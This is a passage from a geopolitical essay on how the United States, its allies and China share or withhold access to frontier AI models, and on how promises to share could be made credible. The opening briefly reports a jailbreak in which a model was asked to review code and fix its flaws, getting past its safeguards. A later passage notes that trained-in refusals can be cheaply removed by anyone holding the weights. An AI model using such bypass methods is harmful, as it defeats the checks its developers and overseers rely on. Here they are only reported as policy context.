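The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

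Anthropic also argued that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because it doubted that anyone could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It said that applying the same standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure, saying the government should act under a law that set out a transparent and fair process.

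Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. The government might have had evidence that it did not share, and a more capable model could do more damage than GPT-5.5 if an attacker kept trying the same jailbreak. But none of this would explain why the order depended on nationality. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Japanese one, and a British hospital looking for security holes in its own network is no threat to the United States.

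The law probably explains part of it. Export controls let the president act immediately, without Congress, but they apply only to foreigners. However, they do not require the government to treat all foreigners alike. American export rules routinely make exceptions for friendly countries, as Biden's tiers did, but the June order apparently made none.

### Eighteen days

G7 leaders met in France three days later. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed access to US AI models with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report. The access would go to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The European Union was already asking for access to Mythos to study what the model might do to banks and other targets. A White House official said only that the administration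 had an open line to its allies and was still addressing its security concerns.

President Macron called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but also a "strictly nationalist" reaction. A spokesman for the European Commission said that no solution should be "discriminatory against partners". The Dominican Republic Post article points out that the order applied to countries that share intelligence with the United States and have promised to defend it.

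On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). More than 100 American organizations got access. The government lifted the order on June 30, 18 days after imposing it.

Favored American organizations thus had a four-day lead over everyone else, which is long enough to fix some urgent software flaws but much too short to build an industry on. The American public had no lead. The government's first concern seems to have been organizations it considered important or safe. If it had been trying to please voters, it could have looked for a way to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, perhaps by letting the company accept a customer's word or a credit card address as proof that the customer was American.

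The allies' complaints may have led to the reversal, but the timing does not prove it, so an ally cannot tell from this episode whether complaining works. Anthropic also wanted its customers back, American users had lost access too, and officials may have concluded that the jailbreak was minor.

### Washington approves the users

After the order ended, the companies still could not decide on their own who got access. From July, the government had to approve the lists of organizations that could use the most capable cybersecurity models, Constantin reports, including the lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, through which it had shared Mythos, and a similar OpenAI program called Daybreak. The administration ran the approvals through a program called Gold Eagle and described participation as voluntary.

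This let officials control access more precisely than the order of June 12 had. They could now admit a Japanese power company and refuse a French bank without changing anyone else's access. Governments that want to use access as leverage need this precision, because a ban on all foreigners leaves them nothing to offer any particular country.

In September the administration asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangerous abilities, until American officials had tested them. The institute was among the organizations that had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The administration made the request even though Britain is one of America's closest allies and the institute had skills that the United States was short of, or at least found useful. It reversed the request in October.

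Britain would still have had access, but later. A government has some reason to want to see its own country's most dangerous technology first, but a testing institute is valuable mainly because it gets access early. If a model reaches British testers a month late, they have a month less to warn British banks about what it can do.

Allies have also gained some access. NATO staff can use OpenAI's cyber model, which has restricted distribution. As the alliance's leader, the United States has good reason to provide this access, since a hacker who breaks into NATO's networks could also reach American secrets. This access gives the allies no say in which model OpenAI builds next or who else may use it.

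### Pax Silica

While it was restricting models, the Trump administration was building a coalition to secure the supplies that AI requires. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded the coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025. By August 2026 its founding declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The signatories promise to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centers, and to depend less on unreliable suppliers, by which they mainly mean China.

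Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said at the Hudson Institute that the United States was looking for "capable partners" with "unique capabilities". Countries get in by offering factories, minerals, money or a useful location in exchange. The National (2026) reported that in June the UAE was a prominent partner in plans to move AI equipment more quickly and safely, after the war with Iran had stopped ships in the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks.

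The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on June 25, while EU citizens still could not use Fable 5. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions better coordination among "trusted allies and partners" and opportunities for European business. Nobody has shown that the EU joined to regain access to Anthropic's models, and preparations to sign had probably begun before the order. But the timing suggests that the order had not made European governments less willing to cooperate with Washington on supplies.

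France was the main skeptic. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France regarded the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". A professor at Fudan University told the newspaper that Europe might come under pressure to buy more American technology. A Chinese state paper has a clear motive to quote such views, but the French complaint predates the article. The Commission defended the declaration as a political statement that is not legally binding.

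That defense also applies to anything the United States promised. Partners cannot sue the United States for cutting off their access to a model, just as it cannot sue them for importing Chinese minerals.

The United States also used the June summit to seek support for its approach to regulation. Nearly three dozen countries signed a second document that commits them to favor growth over strict rules for AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF describes what appears to be the same text, with 35 signatories, as a statement about wider access to AI. The State Department published the list of signatories the same day the Commerce Department was deciding which organizations could have Mythos 5. Washington wanted other governments to regulate American AI lightly while it kept close control of that AI.

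### Ten signatures in San Francisco

On November 15, 2026, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to turn Pax Silica's principles into joint work. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten countries. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were also due to sign that week, according to *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial site 金融界. But ten days after the ceremony, an official Chinese newspaper still counted only ten signatories.

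Five of the nine partners (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in Biden's middle tier. Several countries from his top tier were missing, including France, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chipmaking machines. The United States had moved from choosing countries largely on trust towards choosing them for what they could supply and how willing they were to join.

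According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration asks its signatories to identify and protect sensitive technology, including the parts and knowledge needed to make it, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications. Signatories are to enforce their laws against unwanted access more strictly, and five working groups will cover subjects from innovation policy to security. The arrangement resembles CoCom, except that CoCom's members agreed on lists of banned goods.

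Partners are therefore expected to guard the technology, but they get no defined right to use it. The text mentions the importance of "mutually beneficial access" to new technology without saying who would have access to what. It gives partners no votes like those that Intelsat's members had.

Israel's government presented this as a gain in independence. Erez Askal, who heads its AI directorate, said sovereignty in the AI era comes from "deep alliances" rather than isolation (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026). He may be right that a small country does better inside such a coalition than outside it, but five months earlier the order of June 12 had applied to nationals of Israel and every other founding partner.

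US government funding is modest so far. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, less than a third of one percent of the Marshall Plan's value in 1997 dollars. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had appropriated or officials had spent. A planned cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, was supposed to receive up to $50 million, but the public listing gave its total funding as zero, which may be a clerical error. Private investors could eventually provide far more than the government.

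The Kyoto Vision, which 17 countries endorsed in October, covers a less sensitive subject, government research with AI. *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* (Daws, 2026) describes it as an agenda that deals with access to data, computing and scientific integrity. The White House announced it as the achievement of an American-led coalition. Governments have long found it easier to cooperate on science than on weapons, and endorsing an agenda commits them to little. Its value to the other countries will depend on whether American laboratories open their computers to foreign scientists.

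### Why Chinese companies give away their weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at mathematics and programming. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies have since published the weights of many more models. The best of them are some months behind the leading American models, but anyone with enough computers can run them without China's permission.

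Releasing a model's weights is power sharing in the full sense, because nobody can take the weights back. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, which users of DeepSeek's own app cannot do. Within a month of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

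Chinese companies decided to publish their models, and officials allowed it and later praised it. None of the three forces readily explains why a government would give such models away, but the companies had good commercial reasons to do so. Few customers will pay for a second-best model, but if it is free and nearly as good as the best, programmers all over the world will build on it and improve it.

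American chip controls gave Chinese companies another reason to publish their models' weights. Suppose a Chinese company has enough chips to serve 10 million people, but 50 million want to use its model. It can turn 40 million of them away, or publish the weights and let them run the model on other computers. The company earns nothing directly from those users, but its model may become their standard, and no American competitor gets their business.

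Distrust also gives Chinese developers a reason to release their models' weights. In early 2025, Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended downloads, out of concern for their citizens' data. A hospital that runs the weights on its own machines does not have to send any data to China.

Chinese openness is mostly evidence of what companies do when they are behind and short of chips, and weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do if one of those companies took the lead.

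### Training, infrastructure and a world organization

The Chinese government aims its own offers mainly at developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. China then promised them ten training courses by the end of 2025. Chinese companies also sell networks, cloud services and data centers across Asia, Africa and Latin America, often with loans from state banks.

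Training officials costs little and gives them skills they can keep, but chips are harder to spare. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would use 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips in a national project, then retracted the statement the next day. Huawei said it had not sold such chips in Malaysia. American pressure may have prompted the retraction, but Huawei could not make enough chips even for China at the time.

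In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and said China was willing to share its experience and products. The proposal did not specify how votes would be divided among members or whether the organization would have authority over Chinese companies. Without that authority, it would be a place for distributing benefits, and China, as host, would gain influence over the agenda.

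Chinese officials use the same language against Pax Silica. A foreign ministry spokeswoman responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and warning against closed circles, according to 金融界. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the United States of blockading the AI supply chain.

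### China's draft export controls

A month before that response, on October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and create a simplified licensing process for new open-source exports.

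The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. The exemptions support this to some extent, since a government that wanted to end open publication would not have offered it an easier route.

But officials can refuse even a simple license. Under the draft, the government could let a company publish an ordinary model but stop it from publishing an exceptional one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Officials will therefore know what companies are exporting before they decide what to restrict.

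Like Biden's rule, the Chinese draft is more permissive about foreigners using a model on its owner's computers than about foreigners holding a copy. Both governments probably made this distinction because they can cut off a service but can't take back a copy. The Chinese draft is stricter on open publication, because it would require a license for new open-source exports, whereas Biden's rule did not restrict published weights.

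China has been more consistent than the United States in its statements about sharing AI, and Chinese companies have so far acted in line with those statements. The draft is the first strong sign that the Chinese government wants to be able to stop sharing, though it may also be partly retaliation or leverage in negotiations. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earth minerals, including those used for advanced chips, and suspended them the next month after Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce.

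### Which force predicted what

The predictions based on the three forces differ most for close allies with capable AI industries, such as Britain, France and Japan. American policy has matched each prediction at some point.

| Force | Prediction for such an ally | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters at home | It waits until Americans have access | The release of June 26 and the testing request in September |
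| Rivalry between states | It gets nothing it could build on | The order of June 12 |
| Leadership of an alliance | It gets more than other countries | Biden's top tier and NATO's access to OpenAI's model |

Priority for home users is the most consistent of these. It appears in Biden's rule that cloud companies keep half their computing at home, in Trump's limits on H200 sales, in the release of Mythos 5 and in the request about Britain's institute. But almost any theory of government would predict that officials look after their own country first, so this does little to support selectorate theory in particular. The order of June 12 counts against that theory, because it took a popular product away from American voters.

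Rivalry explains why China was at the bottom of Biden's list, but it is harder to reconcile with the events of the following 18 months. The United States agreed to sell China H200 chips in December 2025 and barred British and Japanese citizens from Fable 5 six months later. A government mainly worried about relative gains would have done the opposite. Defenders of the rivalry explanation could say that any foreign user might leak a model's secrets to China, or that allies are potential rivals in AI, but if officials believed either of these, they changed their minds within three weeks.

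An alliance leader would be expected to exempt its allies from the start, especially when it needed their machines and chemicals. The Trump administration didn't, but moved towards doing so after they protested. The same happened, more slowly, with the testing request. Allies seem to have had enough influence to change decisions, but not enough to be consulted before officials made them.

The forces all favor keeping access revocable, and the United States has consistently done so. Neither administration had a policy of giving allies the weights of a frontier model, and neither gave an ally a vote on its training. Even the best-placed partner could lose a service overnight. Chinese companies are the exception, more because of their position in the market than because of any government's generosity.

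### Other explanations

Security concerns could explain much of what happened in 2026 without any appeal to politics. Mythos was good at finding ways into computer systems, and a cautious government would release such a model in stages, to organizations it could inspect and prosecute, which would naturally be American at first. Security also explains why officials wanted to test models before foreign institutes did.

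Caution explains the release of June 26 better than it explains the earlier order, which looks more like improvisation. Officials who feared hacking would have had little reason to cut off an allied security agency and no reason to rely on nationality, and the government had let Anthropic launch the models only days before the order. Officials also seem to have had no plan for what would happen when the company could not tell its users apart. The letter gave no detailed reasons, and the government abandoned its position in stages over 18 days.

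Even if the administration was improvising, its first reaction is informative. Officials had no time to weigh the interests of allies, so they used the quickest tool available, which separated Americans from everyone else. A government that suddenly had a transformative AI might be just as rushed, and its allies could expect to be cut off first and to negotiate afterwards.

Trump's personal style is another possible cause, since he has treated many of America's alliances as a series of deals. A different president might have called the British and Japanese governments before June 12. Biden put allies in the top tier, while Trump at first gave them no special treatment, which suggests that a leader's views can strongly affect which foreigners get access. But both presidents favored users at home, and both were prepared to trade access for concessions. A change of president in 2029 would be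 less likely to alter those habits.

Two administrations are a small sample, and they dealt with different technologies. Biden's rule mostly covered chips, which take months to deliver, while Trump's officials had to react to a model that was already in use. We can't know whether Biden's officials would have exempted Britain if they had needed to respond quickly to a reported jailbreak.

Commercial pressure almost always favored wider access. Nvidia wanted the tiers abolished and the Chinese market reopened, and got both. The export program serves the same companies. Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, and they were within three weeks. This pattern helps explain why a government so concerned about foreign users kept returning to the policy of selling to them, though it doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome.

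The companies' interest in foreign customers may protect access better than any declaration, as long as those customers are profitable. It does much less for countries that cannot pay, and it could fade if a company found that it earned more by using its best model for research in its own data centers than by serving customers abroad.

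## Whether a promise to share would be kept

A government that needed other countries' chips and factories would have good reason to promise those countries lasting access to its AI. But it would have to keep the promise later, when it might no longer need their chips or factories. Its partners can foresee this, so they may not believe the promise even if the leaders who make it are sincere.

This is a commitment problem, in which others don't believe a promise because the promiser will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the idea to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. No court or police force can hold a state to an agreement, so a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later. Its declining rival may therefore attack early, even if it doesn't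 expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. The two states may be unable to make a deal even if they understand each other's motives perfectly.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that such bargains fail when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. In a simple version of his model, a patient state does better to fight at once if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points (0.2 divided by 0.8). If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. Nuclear weapons should discourage early attacks because they make war more destructive, but a transformative AI could shift power unusually far and fast. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this creates a significant risk of war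 before any state develops superintelligence.

A rising state can try to placate its rival with a series of concessions, but Powell points out that it will stop making them once it is strong enough, which limits what it can credibly promise. The more powerful a government expects its AI to make it, the less it can credibly promise to share later.

### A promise in two steps

Suppose a partner gives the holder of a transformative AI an input, such as chips, that is worth 30 to the holder now. In return, the holder promises to pay the partner 20 later. The input costs the partner 10 to supply, so each gains 10 if both keep their word.

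When the payment of 20 falls due, the holder already has the chips, so it will pay only if it would lose at least that much by breaking its word. If it still needs the partner, it might lose future deliveries worth 25 by refusing, so it pays. If its AI has found a way to replace the partner's chips, it might lose only 5 in goodwill, so it keeps the 20. A partner that expects this will not deliver the chips, and the holder loses its own gain of 10. Even a selfish government can therefore want to make its promise binding.

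A state with a decisive lead has less to lose by breaking a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that states usually punish one another by refusing future deals, which a state far ahead of the rest may not care about. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a state whose economy AI has made many times larger. Its leaders may also change, or want different things once they can dominate others.

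The partner can't solve this by asking for a larger future payment, because a holder that promised 40 would save 40 by refusing to pay. If the holder would lose only 5 by breaking its word, it can credibly promise only 5. The partner therefore needs at least another 5 on delivery to cover its costs, or another 15 to receive the full price. It should ask for something that keeps its value and is hard to take back, and ask while it can still withhold the chips.

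### A jointly owned AI

Partners could instead ask for a share of control before the AI exists. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a plan for this modeled on Intelsat, the satellite organization. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that the chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would pay companies to build AGI and agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

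The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's basic aims and the release of its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

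Requiring other founders to agree would protect the allies more than requiring two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. It would still need the agreement of five of the other eight founders. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, includes only the two-thirds requirement, so the allies would have to insist on the other condition.

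Votes are worth little if the United States can ignore them, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member receives one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line and so reveal the secret. With a more complicated curve, it takes six points instead of two.

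This protects a stored model better than a running one. Chips normally need the decrypted weights to run a model, and half of the chips would be in the United States, where the government could seize them and perhaps copy the weights. Better hardware might prevent that, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technical controls that do not yet exist to the necessary standard.

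The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. Forethought suggests elsewhere that allies could demand such switches in return for chips, so that they could retaliate if the United States withdrew its AI. A shutdown would be a much heavier penalty than a diplomatic protest, but the switches would also let one angry government, or a hacker, stop machines that hospitals and armies relied on.

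*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a safer version, in which several countries regularly send coded messages to the data centers, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centers would shut down only if at least six countries stopped sending them.

MacAskill admits in a footnote that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for" the switches. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The US might accept that more readily because it would keep its own chips after a quarrel, but that would also leave its allies with less protection.

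A government that no longer needed its partners could try to remove the switches or secretly build data centers without them. Its engineers would work beside half of the machines every day, perhaps with the AI's help. The allies would need permanent inspections and the nerve to shut down a nuclear power's most valuable machines. The switches might deter a government still unsure of its strength, but they would be much less reliable against one that had years to prepare.

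The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions too early. But Intelsat's smaller members gained from renegotiating because the American lead had shrunk, and five years after AGI the lead might have grown.

The United States would have some reason to join. Its partners would share the cost, supply talented researchers and give it priority access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. MacAskill thinks such threats would become more plausible if governments believed an intelligence explosion was close. But that belief would also make sole control more tempting to the United States.

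MacAskill leaves China out of the founding members because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. China could invest later. If it stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap, restricted access, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. But by stopping, China would give up its best means of enforcing that promise, so it would have little reason to agree unless it was very far behind or thought the race itself threatened its survival.

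### The case against a joint project

A project that several governments oversee could spend months on a decision while a rival improved its model. MacAskill accepts this risk, but the American majority would settle routine questions quickly. He also wants the project to be able to slow down at dangerous moments, and a large lead would give it time to do so.

Involving more governments also means more people could leak the weights. Bostrom worries about an international staff working under diplomatic protection. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them, but it would be a more attractive target. *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that centralizing American development would probably make theft more difficult while prompting China to try harder. Centralization might even provoke China to blockade Taiwan.

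For sharing, the most important objection to a joint project is that it creates one center of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralizing would be bad for this reason. A single project would end competition between companies selling frontier models, which lets a country refused by one company try another. Even with several companies, a government that controls them all could still shut that country out.

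MacAskill replies that a joint project would limit each member's power better than a purely American one. He concedes that regulated private companies might concentrate power less, and he has become more hesitant about his plan, partly because he now expects commercial incentives to do more to make AI systems behave as intended. The plan would be good for allies if the alternative were an American monopoly, but if they could otherwise choose among several suppliers, they would be giving up that choice for votes that the US government might ignore.

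### Foreign shareholders

Bostrom would leave AI with private companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He calls this open global investment. Shareholders would receive profits and votes, though some shares could carry many more votes than others. Each country might be limited to about 20%.

His main argument is that property law is older and better tested than any new international body. Rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would also want to protect it, and rivals would have an alternative to racing. He adds that the result would be less unequal than a project that only Americans owned. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90–0.92, while a project that all Americans owned equally would score 0.96.

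The company would still be subject to its host government's laws. Suppose it earned 1,000 and paid it all out, with 400 going to foreign shareholders. A special tax of 80% would leave them with 80, although they would own as many shares as before. The government could also forbid the company to sell its best AI abroad, so foreign shareholders would own part of a company whose best AI they couldn't use.

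Bostrom thinks an AI company would be a tempting target for confiscation because it would employ few people for its size and might get the blame for mass unemployment. He suggests protecting it with public pledges, treaties, overseas companies that hold some of the intellectual property, data centers and weights in other countries, and shut-off switches. If they worked, the foreign assets and the switches would make confiscation less rewarding, but a government would have to let the company set them up first.

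Unlike other plans, Bostrom's relies on elite American investors to resist a seizure out of self-interest. Multinational companies sometimes invest alongside prominent local families for a similar reason, to make the government more reluctant to take the companies' property. However, the US government could seize only foreigners' shares and give some of them to its own citizens, in which case the American investors would profit. They might still object for fear that their own shares would be taken next, but oil-producing states took over foreign companies' assets in the 1970s without abolishing private property at home.

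Critics object that even the United States may be unable to make a credible commitment to investors. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust it. That demand is good evidence about a government that needs to keep borrowing, but much weaker evidence about one that could fund itself with its AI.

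Shareholders might also lose control to the company's managers. Forethought warns that nobody has tested corporate governance as a way of controlling political power, and that a chief executive with AGI could start ignoring the board. Bostrom hopes that the company and its host government would restrain each other, since each could block the other's plans. That might prevent a dictatorship, but it would not help foreign investors if the two agreed to exclude them.

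The United States could easily accept a weak version of this plan, because foreigners can already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet, and the government could still tax and regulate them. It would be more likely to resist giving up the right to nationalize the companies or letting them send frontier weights abroad. China could buy shares while continuing its own program, and Bostrom doubts that shares alone would persuade a rival to stop. Chinese leaders would also remember that Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China would also have difficulty as a host, because it limits foreign investment and tightly controls its companies.

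### Laws and treaties

Congress could pass a law guaranteeing allies access to American AI. A president who wanted to cut them off would then have to persuade Congress or break the law. But a later Congress could repeal the law, much as the McMahon Act overrode Roosevelt's wartime promises to Britain. Officials can also withhold what Congress has approved, as they did with HIV funding in 2025. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the United States.

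One proposal is to give Congress more say before the president can launch a first strike. The wording would matter, because an attack by AI might involve no soldiers and end in a day. A 2014 bill might not have covered such an attack, since it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Such laws help only while courts, legislators and officials can make a president obey. In China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, a similar law would reassure foreigners even less.

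A government could also have its AI trained to refuse orders that violate other countries' sovereignty. But anyone with the weights can cheaply undo this training, and other countries could not easily rule out that the government has a secret model without the restriction, or that its next model will lack it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that commitments built into AI systems may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene. Few governments would accept an AI they could never correct, and they would have good reasons to refuse.

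A treaty can include an automatic penalty for breaking it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so Iran's friends on the council could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But the United States left the agreement in 2018 and faced no comparable penalty. Sanctions work against countries that need trade, so they would be a poor way to restrain a government that could make almost everything itself.

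A treaty that prevents the shift in power may be easier to keep than one that promises good behavior afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts such a treaty, with an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China and can act only if both agree. Each country would have to trust the inspections rather than a rival that has superintelligence. Their partners would also have to wait for the benefits they hoped to share.

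*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China would do better to cooperate than to race, because a race risks war and loss of control over the AI. It also argues that any realistic commitment between states is unlikely to change what a state does when its survival is at stake. If so, a treaty between the two countries would last only as long as each thought that building the AI was dangerous to itself. Both could have that reason to sign, although neither has yet acted on it.

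### Payment in advance

A partner that receives its payment on delivery doesn't need to trust the holder's later promises. It could ask for chips in its own data centers or money to build power stations. The holder would then risk the partner taking the payment and stopping deliveries. Trading in small installments could reduce the risk to both sides, since neither could lose more than one installment.

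Even a government that did not depend on anyone else would have to use force or sabotage to take back chips in another country, but it could refuse to replace them as they wore out. The United States has agreed to a similar trade with the United Arab Emirates, offering access to chips in return for investment, but it would be more reluctant to supply a potential rival. China has fewer chips to spare and could more easily share model weights, as its companies already do, though perhaps not those of the world's leading model.

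Patell and Guest also discuss escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that a government forfeits if it breaks its promise. Money is a poor deposit because the government eventually gets it back and can break its promise the next day. AI chips work better because the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control, use them remotely for as long as it liked, and lose them if it broke the agreement.

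The deposit has to be worth more than the government would gain by breaking its promise. American chips worth 100 held abroad could deter Washington from cutting off an ally to save 50, but not from taking a chance at world domination worth 1,000. A government with a decisive advantage might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host country could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the attacker would have to strike two targets at once. They still regard the idea as speculative and far outside normal national security policy.

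| Device | Would it bind a government that needs no one? | Would the United States accept it? | Would China accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Only while the switches work and it has no other frontier AI | Perhaps, if it needs money and chips, but probably without the switches | Unlikely unless it is far behind |
| Foreign shareholders | No, because it can tax or seize their shares | Yes, if it keeps its legal powers | As an investor, while building its own AI |
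| Domestic law | Only while others at home can enforce it | Yes, since it can repeal the law | Perhaps, but the Party could change the law |
| Treaty with sanctions | No | If it wants to reassure others | If it wants to reassure others |
| Payment in advance | Yes, unless it uses force | If it urgently needs something | More easily in weights than in chips |
| Chips held abroad | Only against minor betrayals | Only if it greatly fears an attack | Unlikely while chips are scarce |

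### Partners with something left to withhold

A government may never be certain that it can do without partners, and its partners won't be certain either. In the two-step example, a 60% chance that the holder will still need the partner makes the promised 20 worth 12 on average, slightly more than the 10 it costs to supply the chips. Patell and Guest similarly argue that rivals may need only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse choice, and only until they catch up.

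Partners can make a promise to share more likely to be kept by remaining hard to replace. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that putting an AI's ideas to use still takes physical work, such as testing medicines and building factories and robots. European countries, Japan and South Korea are good at such work, and the United States would lose more by breaking a promise to a country that did it well. But like the chip suppliers' leverage, this leverage would last only until AI could do the work.

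Leicht also wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, which Reed reports would cost them about $500 billion over four years. These countries would then lose less if the United States broke its promise to share, though having their own models would not force it to keep the promise. Even a model a year behind might keep hospitals and tax offices running after the United States cut off access, but it would be a poor defense against a better AI used as a weapon.
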